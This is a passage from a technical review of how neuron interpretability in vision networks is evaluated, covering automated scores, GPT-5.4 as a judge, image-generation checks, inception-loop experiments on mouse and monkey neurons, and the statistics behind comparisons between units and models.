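The result could affect comparisons between networks. The two networks in the human control differed by 6.4 percentage points, while the average automatic scores of hundreds of networks differ by only about 11 points from lowest to highest. The 0.80 correlation doesn't rule this out, because people and the software may agree partly as a result of elimination helping both on the same units.

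### Scoring 70 million units

Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks because the calculation takes less than an hour per network on one graphics processor. They estimate that testing the same units with people would cost over a billion dollars. Almost all the networks came from timm, a public library of image models.

The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Their best units all scored around 0.95, so the averages differed mostly because of the worst units. Some networks had a separate group of units with scores only slightly above 0.5, which suggests that a minority of very obscure units lowers the average.

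Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. The paper reports this correlation as −0.5 (−0.55 for ranks) in its text but −0.54 (−0.59 for ranks) in its graph, so accuracy accounts for 25% to 29% of the variation in scores. The sample of 835 networks is much larger than Colin and colleagues' six models, but many of the networks are close variants of the same designs, so they aren't all independent.

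The score itself could also cause part of this trend. DreamSim can miss what a fence and a tennis racket have in common, so a unit that responds to mesh in many settings could get a low score even if people would understand it. If more accurate networks have more such units, their scores will fall faster than their interpretability. Human answers for a few dozen units from the most accurate networks would show whether this happens.

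Zimmermann and colleagues found the same trade-off within one network. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and calculated the score after each. The score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which are easy to recognise and slightly useful (blue makes a fish more likely), and later replaces some of them with more complicated ones.

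The network scored above 0.5 before any training. Many of its units depended heavily on colour, so their top photographs looked alike. As in Passi and colleagues' experiment with people, 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline, and a trained unit's score should be reported with the score for an untrained network of the same design.

Layer scores tended to rise with depth, apart from a dip near the start and another near the end. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85. Wider layers of these types also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.94. But Zimmermann and colleagues calculated these correlations after averaging the layers into 30 groups by depth and five groups by width. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers, so we can't tell from either correlation how well depth or width predicts the score of a particular layer.

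They also tried the score on sparse autoencoders. In one GoogLeNet layer, the autoencoders' features scored about as well as ordinary units, which averaged 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer, the features averaged up to 0.92, compared with 0.85 for ordinary units. Sparse autoencoders may therefore help most in layers that are already hard to interpret, although two layers are too few to be sure.

### Scores for feature visualisations

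All these scores used photographs as references. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated the score with feature visualisations as references, keeping the test images and α the same. Across networks, this version correlated at 0.95 with people's accuracy on the equivalent task (the rank correlation was 0.88).

They do not report a correlation across units, which a researcher would need to judge individual visualisations. A measure can do well across networks and much worse across units, as LPIPS did, so it is unclear whether the score could be used to tell which of two images of channel 212 would help a person more.

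DreamSim may also perform worse here because it has to compare a photograph with a pink and green lattice. The difference in style may lower all the similarities and shrink the gaps between them. If it does, p will stay closer to 0.5, and α may need a new value. The paper acknowledges that different kinds of explanation might need different settings. Anyone comparing MACO with VITAL this way should first collect human answers for the same units and images.

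### A vision-language model as the judge

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, might identify what two photographs have in common, such as the mesh in a fence and a racket, while a similarity score can't. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used one such model, GPT-5.4, to judge thousands of neurons. They tested whether neurons that recur in independently trained networks are more often monosemantic than other neurons, and whether the difference grows with network size.

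To find the recurring neurons, they ran the same images through two networks, resized the activation maps to a common grid, and correlated each neuron in one network with each neuron in the other across all positions in all images. Two neurons match only if each correlates best with the other. For example, if neuron 212 in the first network correlates best with neuron 57 in the second, but neuron 57 correlates better with neuron 30 in the first, then neuron 212 has no match.

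In the vision experiments, each pair of networks included a diffusion model. It has activations only while generating an image, so Dravid and colleagues used 50,000 images it had generated from ImageNet's class names. To check whether synthetic images distort the matching, they matched two ordinary vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, on both real and generated images. The generated images gave about 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the two sets of matches had an intersection over union of roughly 0.8.

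The matching rule doesn't require a minimum correlation, so some pairs could match by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with untrained networks, using three random seeds. They found very few matches, and the number didn't grow consistently with network size.

In trained networks, the number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons therefore gave only three to five times as many matches, so recurring neurons made up a smaller share of larger networks. DINOv3 showed no clear trend.

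For each neuron, GPT-5.4 received a grid of the 20 images with the highest average activation. Each image appeared beside its activation map and a copy of the image with the map laid over it. GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a single visual feature explained all 20 responses, answer true or false, and add a short description. According to the prompt, the feature could be a texture or pattern with no obvious name.

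At each network size, Dravid and colleagues tested five separate subsets of recurring neurons and five of other neurons, with 100 neurons in each subset. As OpenCLIP models got larger, GPT-5.4 labelled a growing share of the recurring neurons as monosemantic and a shrinking share of the others. The same happened in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models.

With 500 neurons of each kind per model, chance differences between samples should be only a few percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-5.4's answers is a bigger concern. If GPT-5.4 became more lenient or stricter with larger models, both shares should move in the same direction, so the opposite trends are reassuring.

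The shares themselves are much less informative. As the researchers raised the number of images from 2 to 50, the share of monosemantic neurons fell, because a common feature is easier to find in two images than in fifty, but the gap between recurring and other neurons stayed about the same.

Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how broad a single feature can be. Dravid and colleagues note that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if "mammals" is one feature, but polysemantic if each species is a separate feature. They therefore use the results to compare groups of neurons, not to judge individual ones.

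### Checking the judge

To test GPT-5.4's reliability, Dravid and colleagues gave it a prediction task. It received the same grid of 20 images for a random OpenCLIP neuron, followed by ten new images without activation maps. Five were the next-highest in the neuron's ranking, and five came at random from the bottom half. GPT-5.4 had to pick the ones that would activate the neuron. Over five runs with 100 neurons each, the results were:

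| Measure | Meaning | GPT-5.4 | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all ten images it classified correctly | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Precision | Share of its picks that were right | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of the five activating images it picked | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| F1 | A combination of precision and recall | 0.76 | 0.49 |

On average, it found about 3.5 of the five activating images and wrongly picked about 0.5 others. This is well above chance, but no people did the same task, so we don't know whether they would score higher or lower than 79%.

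The task also tests a different skill from the one the study relies on, which is judging whether a neuron is monosemantic. If the top 20 images for the earlier donut-and-carrot neuron include both foods, GPT-5.4 could correctly pick new photographs of donuts and carrots, yet wrongly call the neuron monosemantic because "food" covers everything. A better check would compare GPT-5.4's true-or-false answers with people's, and include artificial sets that mix the top images of two clear neurons.

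GPT-5.4 might do fairly well without the 20 reference images. The five activating images probably resemble each other, while the five random ones don't, so it could often answer correctly by picking the more similar group. Repeating the task with another neuron's references would show how much of the 79% comes from this. Dravid and colleagues used untrained networks as a baseline for the matching but not for the judge, so it is also unclear how often GPT-5.4 would call neurons in an untrained network monosemantic.

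Direct comparisons between software and people have so far been very small. GPT-5.4 agreed with the four human raters in Zhou and colleagues' panel about which method gave the clearest images, but that was a single choice among three methods. Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to predict how strongly each patch of a photograph activates a feature, as their language model had done. They began with 21 participants and tested only two features, bare branches and water. Even so, each person took 25 minutes on average to rate 16 patches in each of ten photographs per feature. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the model, because it had only captions while the people saw the photographs.

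### Generating images from a description

A written description of a neuron can be tested without a human judge. If "wire mesh" is correct for channel 212, new pictures of wire mesh should activate it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* gives the description to an image generator and calculates the activation rate, which is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of dataset photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the activation rate was 98% for a curly, dense coat but 26% for small, round whiskers, although both descriptions came from highly activating photographs.

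On ResNet-50, the paper's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 45–58% for six other methods. However, the method discards every description that scores below its initial average and then recalculates the average. If four descriptions had rates of 100%, 80%, 40% and 20%, this step alone would raise the average from 60% to 90%. Without the verification stage, the paper's average was 73%, which is a fairer comparison with the other methods. The activation rate was lower (75%) for a network trained on satellite images, which look quite unlike the generator's usual output.

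*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) uses this kind of test to improve a neuron's description. A language model proposes a description, a generator makes five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on those images is the description's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to try to propose a better description, usually for ten rounds. One neuron's description changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" because images of weightlifting activated the neuron more strongly.

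LINE did very well on a benchmark that also uses generated images. Depending on the network, an image generated from LINE's description had a 93–97% chance of activating the neuron more than a control image did. But this benchmark favours LINE, because LINE chooses descriptions whose generated images activate the neuron.

A second measure correlated each neuron's activations with SigLIP's scores for how well images matched the neuron's description. LINE's correlations were only 0.03 to 0.08. We shouldn't expect high values, because most images have nothing to do with a given description, but the ranking of the methods also changed. On both networks trained to recognise places, an older method called DnD had higher correlations than LINE.

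A description can have a perfect activation rate and still be wrong. "Tiger behind a wire fence" would pass for channel 212 because every generated image would contain a fence, and "wire fence" would pass even though the channel also responds to teapots. A researcher can catch the first error by generating images of tigers without fences, and the second by checking whether the description fits all the photographs that activate the channel strongly, including those below the top 20.

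### Scores earned by shortcuts

Automated tests can also contain clues that give away the answer. The most detailed evidence comes from tests of written descriptions of language model features. A second model is given a description and a snippet of text with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked, and it classifies the marked tokens as fitting the description or not. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 such tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored on the website Neuronpedia.

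Most snippets with an active feature were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive snippets, was 97.9%. The language models given the descriptions reached only 83.8%.

The 97.9% is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. When he assumed random positions for the marks in inactive snippets, the rule's accuracy fell to 88.0%, and it no longer beat the language models on significantly more than half of the tests. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 96.9%.

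None of this proves that the language models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely chose that answer. Chen also compared one scoring model's results for 49 features on the stored snippets and on new ones cut at random positions. The two rankings of features correlated at 0.73, and his test didn't show that the shortcut had changed the order. But the shortcut makes the level of a score hard to interpret, because a rule can score higher than 84% without using the description.

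Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score. Shuffling the descriptions between features is another useful control. The scoring model's predictions on the randomly cut snippets correlated at 0.33 with the true activations when it had the right descriptions, but at only 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled, so it was clearly using them. He also cites Heap and others, who found that sparse autoencoders get high automated scores even on language models with random weights.

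Vision tests can have clues of their own, though not these exact ones. For example, the photographs that strongly activate a unit might all be brighter than the others, or show a larger object. A researcher can look for such clues by measuring how often simple rules, such as "choose the more colourful photograph", give the right answer without any reference images.

Shortcuts become more serious if researchers train networks to get high scores. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to make their score usable in training, but warn that a network might then score well while remaining just as hard to understand. The untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance with units that depended heavily on colour, so training could easily raise a network's score by making more units respond to the overall colour of a photograph. Those units would be easy for both DreamSim and human participants, even if the network's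 important computations happened in other units.

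## How are images synthesised for biological neurons tested?

An image optimised to raise a score may score highly only on the model that computed the score. Neuroscientists face the same risk when they use a model of a biological neuron to design an image for that neuron, but they can test the image by showing it to the animal and recording the neuron's response.

### From a mouse to a model and back

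In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker and Sinz, with eight colleagues, tested neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They named the procedure an inception loop:

1. On the first day, show an awake mouse 5,000 different photographs once each and another 100 photographs ten times each. Record more than 2,000 neurons with a microscope that detects a fluorescent sign of their activity.
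2. Overnight, train a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to the 5,000 photographs, and test it on the other 100.
3. Optimise an image for a chosen neuron's predicted response, starting from random noise. The result is the neuron's most exciting input (MEI), which is a feature visualisation under another name.
4. On a later day, find the same neurons again, show each MEI and each control image 20 times in random order, and average the responses.

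The responses are noisy, partly because a mouse's neurons respond differently when the mouse runs or looks elsewhere. The network therefore also took running, pupil size and eye position into account, and it reached 78% of the accuracy that the noise allowed. For step 3, the researchers trained four copies of the network from different random starting weights and followed the average of their gradients, which suppressed fine-grained noise that depended on the starting image.

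They repeated the loop in five mice, with 150 neurons in each. All five mice saw the first control below, and one mouse also saw the other three:

| Control image | Neurons that responded more to the MEI | Significantly more to the MEI | Significantly more to the control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best image according to a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best patch of blurred stripes | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
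| Best photograph, cropped to the MEI's shape | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs and the first three controls had the same average brightness and contrast, so the neurons' stronger responses to the MEIs weren't due to either. The patch of stripes is a demanding control because textbooks describe such patches as the ideal image for these neurons.

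Eleven of the 150 neurons responded significantly more to the cropped photograph than to their MEI. About 4 would do so by chance if the images made no difference, so a few neurons probably do respond more to the photograph. The model also chose that photograph from 5,000 new ones. If it underestimated the response to a better one, the MEI was compared with a weaker photograph than it should have been.

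The choice of neurons also favoured the MEIs. Walker and Sinz chose neurons with reliable, predictable responses for which the convolutional network beat the linear model by the most. The network's MEI is more likely to beat the linear model's image on these neurons than on others.

These counts show how many neurons preferred the MEI, but not by how much. In the fitted model, only 1.6% of photographs reached half of the MEI's activation, and 0.04% (two of the 5,000) reached three quarters. These figures are predictions from the same model that produced the MEI, so they may overestimate its advantage.

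Each neuron also generally responded more to its own MEI than to those made for the other 149 neurons, so the method had not found one pattern that excites every neuron.

But an MEI does not necessarily predict well how a neuron responds to photographs. Walker and Sinz used each image as a template and scored new photographs by how well they matched it. The linear model's image predicted the neurons' responses better than the MEI did, even though it excited them less.

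Other controls match the MEI's pixels more closely. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* synthesised several different images that should all excite the same neuron, and compared them with control images just as far from the MEI in pixel values. The controls produced about 55% of the response. Some changes to an MEI therefore reduce the neuron's response much more than others of the same size.

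### Stronger responses in monkeys

*Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) tested synthesised images on area V4 of the monkey's visual cortex, which responds to curves, textures and parts of shapes. The authors report that their images raised activity at chosen recording sites (each electrode picks up one or a few neurons) above naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control many sites independently, and call the results unprecedented but not yet perfect.

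The images called "naturally occurring" may be partly artificial. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* uses what appear to be the same recordings, from three monkeys, and describes the natural images as 640 grey pictures of computer-drawn objects pasted onto random backgrounds. They include only 64 different objects, so the object that a site responds to most strongly could easily be missing. The measurements are precise because the monkeys saw each image 31 to 51 times. Averaging n responses divides the random error by √n, so 36 repeats would make it six times smaller.

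Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did without a fitted model of the neuron. They used an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and searched for the best list with a genetic algorithm:

1. Show the monkey 40 synthetic images, each for a tenth of a second, and count the neuron's spikes (electrical pulses).
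2. Keep the ten lists whose images produced the strongest responses.
3. Make 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the existing ones, favouring those with strong responses.
4. Repeat for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

Between the synthetic images, the monkey saw a fixed set of reference pictures of faces, body parts, places and simple drawings. The neuron's response to these stayed steady or fell slightly, which suggests that its rising response to the synthetic images was not due to a general increase in activity.

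The researchers ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to objects and faces. Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 experiments, with average increases of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. The best synthetic image produced a significantly stronger response than the best reference image in 24 experiments and a significantly weaker response in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. In one exception, the recording site responded more strongly to photographs of a masked animal keeper, by four spikes per second, or 3.7% of its maximum.

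The highest of many noisy responses tends to overestimate how strongly that image drives the neuron. Suppose every image produces an average of 50 spikes per second, with a standard deviation of 10 between measurements. The highest of 100 measurements will be about 75, and the highest of 10,000 will be about 89. An evolution of 250 generations produces 10,000 responses to synthetic images. A permutation test can account for this in the significance calculation, but the measured advantage will still be too large.

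Researchers can test the highest-scoring images by measuring the neuron's responses to them again. Two days after one evolution experiment, Ponce and colleagues showed the same neuron 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each of 210 generations, 10 to 12 times each. The images from later generations again produced stronger responses than those from earlier ones.

They also tested whether an evolved image predicts the response to photographs. They ranked photographs by their similarity to the evolved image in a late layer of AlexNet, then showed the neuron the ten nearest, ten from the middle and the ten farthest. Responses fell from each group to the next by a median of 6 to 21 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Photographs close to another neuron's evolved image would be a useful extra control, because some photographs may excite most neurons in the area.

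Neurons in primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, so the researchers could check their method against a known answer. They measured each site's preferred angles with striped patterns and compared them with the angles in its evolved image. The average correlation over six experiments was 0.59, and 0.01 after shuffling.

An evolved image still depends on what its generator can produce. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* used one neuron's responses to guide evolution in two generators at once, one that favours whole objects and one that favours textures. The monkey saw images from both generators in random order, so a loose electrode or drowsiness would have affected both sets equally. As with artificial units, features that appear in both final images are better evidence of what the neuron responds to than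 features that appear in only one.

### Which neurons prefer similar images?

In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* (2026, first posted in 2023), Willeke, Restivo and colleagues synthesised MEIs for more than 1,200 neurons and checked some of these images in the animals. To find out whether neighbouring neurons prefer similar features, they inserted their probes at right angles to the brain's surface and recorded columns of neurons.

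People judged the similarity of MEIs by eye, and it was also measured using embeddings of the images from a network. The network was trained by contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of related images (two MEIs of one neuron, for example) closer together and pushes the others apart. Neurons on the same probe often had similar MEIs, and the neurons as a whole tended to fall into groups that shared a preferred feature.

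The journal eLife assessed the study's evidence as generally solid but asked for more controls on why the neurons' images are similar and how far the results depend on modelling choices. Besides being close together, neurons on one probe respond to overlapping parts of the scene and are recorded on the same day. If one network predicts them all, errors in its shared layers could also make their MEIs look similar. Comparing them with neurons elsewhere in the cortex that were recorded on the same day and predicted by the same network would separate these causes.

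Researchers can avoid judging the pictures altogether by showing each neuron the other's image, as the mouse experiment did. Let a_A(x_B) be neuron A's response, above its resting level, to the image made for neuron B. One possible similarity score is:

S(A, B) = ½ · [ a_A(x_B)/a_A(x_A) + a_B(x_A)/a_B(x_B) ]

Suppose neuron A responds with 40 to its own image and 30 to B's, while neuron B responds with 20 to its own image and 5 to A's. The score is ½ × (30/40 + 5/20) = ½ × (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5. The two ratios are worth reporting separately, because A responds well to B's image but B hardly responds to A's.

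Two neurons may also be excited by the same images but suppressed by different ones. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* therefore synthesised both the most and the least exciting image for neurons in monkey V1 and V4. It also used its models to rank more than a million natural images by predicted response, far more than could be shown to a monkey.

### An optimised face for a model of the human brain

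In May 2026, Bladon and Bent carried out only the first half of the loop. They used TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain scans at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a video model. They optimised still images for seven regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. For each region, they maximised the average prediction inside it minus the average elsewhere, with a mild penalty on strong waves in the image.

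The optimised image reached a predicted activation of 0.339 in the face area, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. This is the roughly fourfold advantage over a photograph mentioned earlier. The prediction is for a whole region rather than a single neuron, and nobody showed the image to a person in a scanner.

The factor of four is also fragile. It comes from comparing the optimised image with a single photograph, whereas the mouse study searched 5,000 photographs for the strongest. The ratio also depends on where the scale's zero is set, which here is the average activity. Measured from the response to noise instead, the predicted response to the optimised image is 3.6 times as strong as the response to the photograph (0.359 against 0.100).

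Testing each image on the other regions shows that some images are only weakly selective for their target region. The image for V3, an early visual area, produced a response of 0.251 in V4 but only 0.179 in V3. The paper calls this the only case in which another region responded more than the target, but V2's image also produced a larger response in V1 (0.158) than in V2 (0.138).

All five random starts for the face area produced images with facial features, though the image with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing the image to display by eye, and in their main figure they replaced one of the five with the clearest face they had ever produced. This makes a better illustration but reintroduces the problem of hand-picked examples.

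### Applying the same controls to artificial units

Matched controls carry over directly. Feature visualisations often have strong colours and harsh contrast, which can raise activations on their own. A researcher can give the lattice for channel 212 the average brightness m and contrast c of the fence photograph before comparing them:

x′ = m + c · (x − x̄)/σ

Here x̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lattice's own pixel values. If this lowered the lattice's activation from 48 to 18, its advantage over the photograph's 12 would shrink from a factor of 4 to 1.5. Reporting both numbers is best, because a unit might really respond to contrast.

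To test an image on a model not used for synthesis, a researcher could optimise it on several networks trained from different seeds, then show it to one she left out and measure the response of the unit whose activations best match the original's. If a real neuron responds weakly to its MEI, the model was wrong about that neuron. But channel 212 responds to the lattice whether or not the matching unit does, so a weak response from that unit shows only that the other network works differently.

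Repeated measurement also serves a different purpose in a trained network, which normally gives the same activation every time it processes an image. Showing the lattice 20 times would add nothing. Useful repeats instead measure the variation across new seeds, small shifts of the image, other photographs and other units.

A researcher can also measure an artificial unit's response to every photograph in a dataset, and so know exactly which one activates it most. Before working with monkeys, Ponce and colleagues tried their method on 100 random units in each of four layers of CaffeNet. Most of the evolved images activated their unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later evaluated the method more thoroughly on artificial units, because the same experiments would be impractical with real neurons.

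Checking that a synthesised image activates its target is a much weaker test for an artificial unit than for a biological neuron. A mouse's neuron may fail to respond to its MEI, so a strong response is evidence that the model has learned something true about the neuron. With an artificial unit, the optimiser has already used the unit's own activation to produce the image, so the check can hardly fail. Ponce and colleagues' test with near and far photographs is more demanding, because the optimisation doesn't guarantee that photographs resembling the lattice will activate channel 212 more than photographs resembling another channel's image.

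## Which statistics make comparisons between neurons, methods and models meaningful?

Suppose a researcher uses a thousand photographs to confirm that those resembling the lattice activate channel 212 more than those resembling another channel's image. Her result still applies to only one channel. To draw a conclusion about the visualisation method or the whole network, she has to test other channels too, and her margin of error depends mainly on how many she tests.

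### Levels of sampling

Data from these experiments has several levels: images within units, units within layers, layers within models and trials within participants. The claim being tested determines which level to count. If the claim is about how well MACO explains ResNet-50, each unit of ResNet-50 is one observation. Colin and colleagues collected thousands of clicks, but they have only six observations for a claim that foundation models are harder to interpret than classifiers, because each model counts as one.

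How a researcher samples units also affects what the average means. In their nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers. Suppose a network has one layer of 64 units that average 75% and another of 1,024 units that average 85%. Picking the layer first gives an expected score of 80%, while picking from all the units at once gives 84%. Either average is legitimate, but a comparison between networks should use the same one for both.

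Each unit in that study had 30 answers, three for each set of images. Three answers about the same pair of test photographs provide less information than three answers about different pairs, because an unusually easy pair is easy for everyone.

### The design effect

Suppose participants give 2,400 answers, 30 for each of 80 units, and 80% are right. If all the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/2,400) = 0.008. But some units are easier than others, so 30 answers about one easy unit mostly repeat the same information, and the actual standard error is larger.

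Education researchers have the same problem with students in the same seminar group. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per unit, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance due to differences between units. If the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15, their variance is 0.0225. The total variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so ρ is 0.0225/0.16 = 0.14. This is ordinary, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20. With 30 answers per unit, D is 5.1. The 2,400 answers therefore give only as much precision as about 470 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.018 instead of 0.008.

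Unequal numbers of answers per unit increase D further. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* replaces m with (CV² + 1)m̄, where m̄ is the average number of answers per unit and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by m̄. If quality checks left units with 30 answers on average and a standard deviation of 15, D would rise from 5.1 to 6.1.

Ignoring the design effect produces false positives. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* warns of this for repeated measurements from the same nerve cell. If a researcher compares two networks with 30 answers per unit and the same ρ, a test that ignores the design effect will give about 38% false positives instead of the intended 5%.

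The amount by which the naive standard error understates the correct one varies a lot between datasets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it for language models on tests with several questions about each passage. On one test, with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On another, with about three per passage, it was 10% larger.

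Correlation between answers from the same person could also matter for ViT-B/32's score in the control experiment on elimination by Colin and colleagues. The published interval of 51.3% to 55.9% is calculated as if all 1,840 trials were independent, but they came from 46 people who each completed 40. A design effect above about 2.5 would widen the interval enough to include 50%, and an intraclass correlation of 0.04 between one person's answers would produce an effect that large.

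### Resampling units

A bootstrap estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data. A hierarchical bootstrap does this level by level. *Quantification of the effect of hemodynamic occlusion in two-photon imaging*, a study of mouse cortex, resampled its imaging sites and then the neurons within each site. For the 80 units, the same procedure would be:

1. Draw 80 units from the 80 tested, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some units appear twice and others not at all.
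2. For each unit drawn, draw 30 of its answers in the same way.
3. Average all the answers.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

This method prevents a few unusual units from looking like overwhelming evidence. *Dissociation of task engagement and arousal effects in auditory cortex and midbrain* uses it because a single recording with a spuriously large effect could bias a test that treats every neuron as independent.

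However, step 2 counts some of the error twice. The units' measured averages already vary partly because each comes from a limited number of answers, and resampling the answers adds that variation again. This makes the standard error about 8% too large in this example, and would make it about 20% too large with 800 units and three answers each.

Skipping step 2 and keeping each drawn unit's answers together avoids this. *Functional geometry of auditory cortical resting state networks derived from intracranial electrophysiology* calls this method a cluster bootstrap and prefers it for such data, partly because it needs fewer assumptions than a mixed model. The error bars in the nine-network study come from bootstrapping unit averages, which does the same thing.

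### A mixed model with crossed effects

Resampling units doesn't account for differences between participants. Participants and units are crossed, meaning that each person answers questions about many units and each unit gets answers from many people. A mixed model can estimate both sources of variation at once:

log( p/(1 − p) ) = β + u + v

Here p is the probability that a particular person answers correctly about a particular unit, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The term β depends on the experimental condition, u on how good the person is at the task, and v on how easy the unit is. The model treats u and v as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. If the people and units are a fair sample, the conclusions apply to other people and units like them.

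This is how Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, analysed a test of whether features in one network correspond to features in another. Participants saw the top images for a sparse-autoencoder feature in one network, then two sets of images from another network. One set belonged to the supposedly corresponding feature and the other to a random feature. Eight volunteers gave 2,063 answers:

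| Features | Chose the corresponding feature | Odds ratio compared with control (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control, from autoencoders trained without alignment | 51.7% | – |
| Poorly aligned, according to an automatic score | 58.6% | 1.85 (1.56 to 2.22) |
| Well aligned, according to the same score | 66.5% | 2.75 (2.27 to 3.34) |

An odds ratio of 2.75 means that the odds of a correct answer are 2.75 times as high for the same person and an equally easy feature. The raw percentages give a ratio of only 1.85 for the well-aligned features, because averaging over easy and hard features pulls the percentages closer together. The difference in percentage points, 14.8 here, is therefore also worth reporting.

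Accuracy varied far more between features than between people, with standard deviations of 1.57 and 0.20 on the scale of the logarithm above. If an average person is right about an average feature 65% of the time, they would be right 28% of the time about a feature one standard deviation harder and 90% of the time about one that much easier. A person one standard deviation worse or better than average would be right about the average feature 60% or 69% of the time. The estimate for people is less certain because there were eight participants, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers.

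The published intervals also look too narrow. If all the answers were independent, the standard error for the difference between well-aligned and control features would be about 0.11 on the logarithmic scale. Allowing for differences between features should normally increase that error, but the model gives 0.099. Dhimoila and colleagues fitted the model with software that approximates the calculation, which may have understated the uncertainty. The difference in the raw percentages is large enough that the main result probably holds. But the comparison is between features with very high and very low alignment, so typical features would differ less.

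### More units or more trials?

Miller splits the error in an average score into two parts. For n units with K answers each:

standard error = √( (V + W/K)/n )

V is the variance of the units' true accuracies, 0.0225 in the example, and W is the average variance of single answers about the same unit, 0.16 − 0.0225 = 0.1375. More answers per unit reduce only W/K, while more units reduce both parts. With 2,400 answers to spend, the options include:

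| Units | Answers per unit | Standard error | 95% interval around 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 30 | 0.018 | 76.4% to 83.6% |
| 240 | 10 | 0.012 | 77.6% to 82.4% |
| 800 | 3 | 0.009 | 78.2% to 81.8% |

Even with unlimited answers, 80 units would leave a standard error of 0.017, so reducing it further would require more units. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* similarly concludes that, in health surveys, visiting more places is more efficient than examining more people in each.

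Adding new units takes computing time, though. Zimmermann and colleagues needed between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor to generate one batch of visualisations, so 800 batches would take between 27 and 1,200 hours. Three answers are also far too few to judge a particular unit.

Colin and colleagues tested this choice in a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, which had an average score of 0.5555. They drew smaller samples from the pilot data, 200 for each design, and measured how much the average varied:

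| Units kept | Published spread | Estimated error for the whole network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| All 80 | – | 0.011 |

The published spread understates the uncertainty because it measures variation around the average of the same 80 neurons. It would be zero for a sample of all 80, even though another 80 neurons would give a different average. The published values are close to what sampling without replacement would produce if the neurons' scores had a standard deviation of 0.098. The last column divides 0.098 by the square root of the number of neurons sampled.

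The pilot also reduced the number of answers per unit, apparently keeping all 80 units. The spread was 0.038 with one answer per unit and 0.028 with three answers about the same image. Three independent answers would have reduced it to 0.022, so another answer about the same image is less useful than an answer about a new one.

Colin and colleagues conclude that the number of units matters more, partly because the spread was smaller with 30 fully measured units than with three answers per unit. But if the three-answer design kept all 80 units, this result supports the opposite conclusion, because cutting answers increased the spread more than cutting units did. The 30 units also required 900 answers, compared with 240 for the three-answer design, if the full data had three answers for each of ten images, as in the nine-network study. It is fairer to compare the 30 units with 80 units that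 had one answer for each of ten images. That design required 800 answers and had a spread of only 0.008, which supports testing more units.

### The noise ceiling

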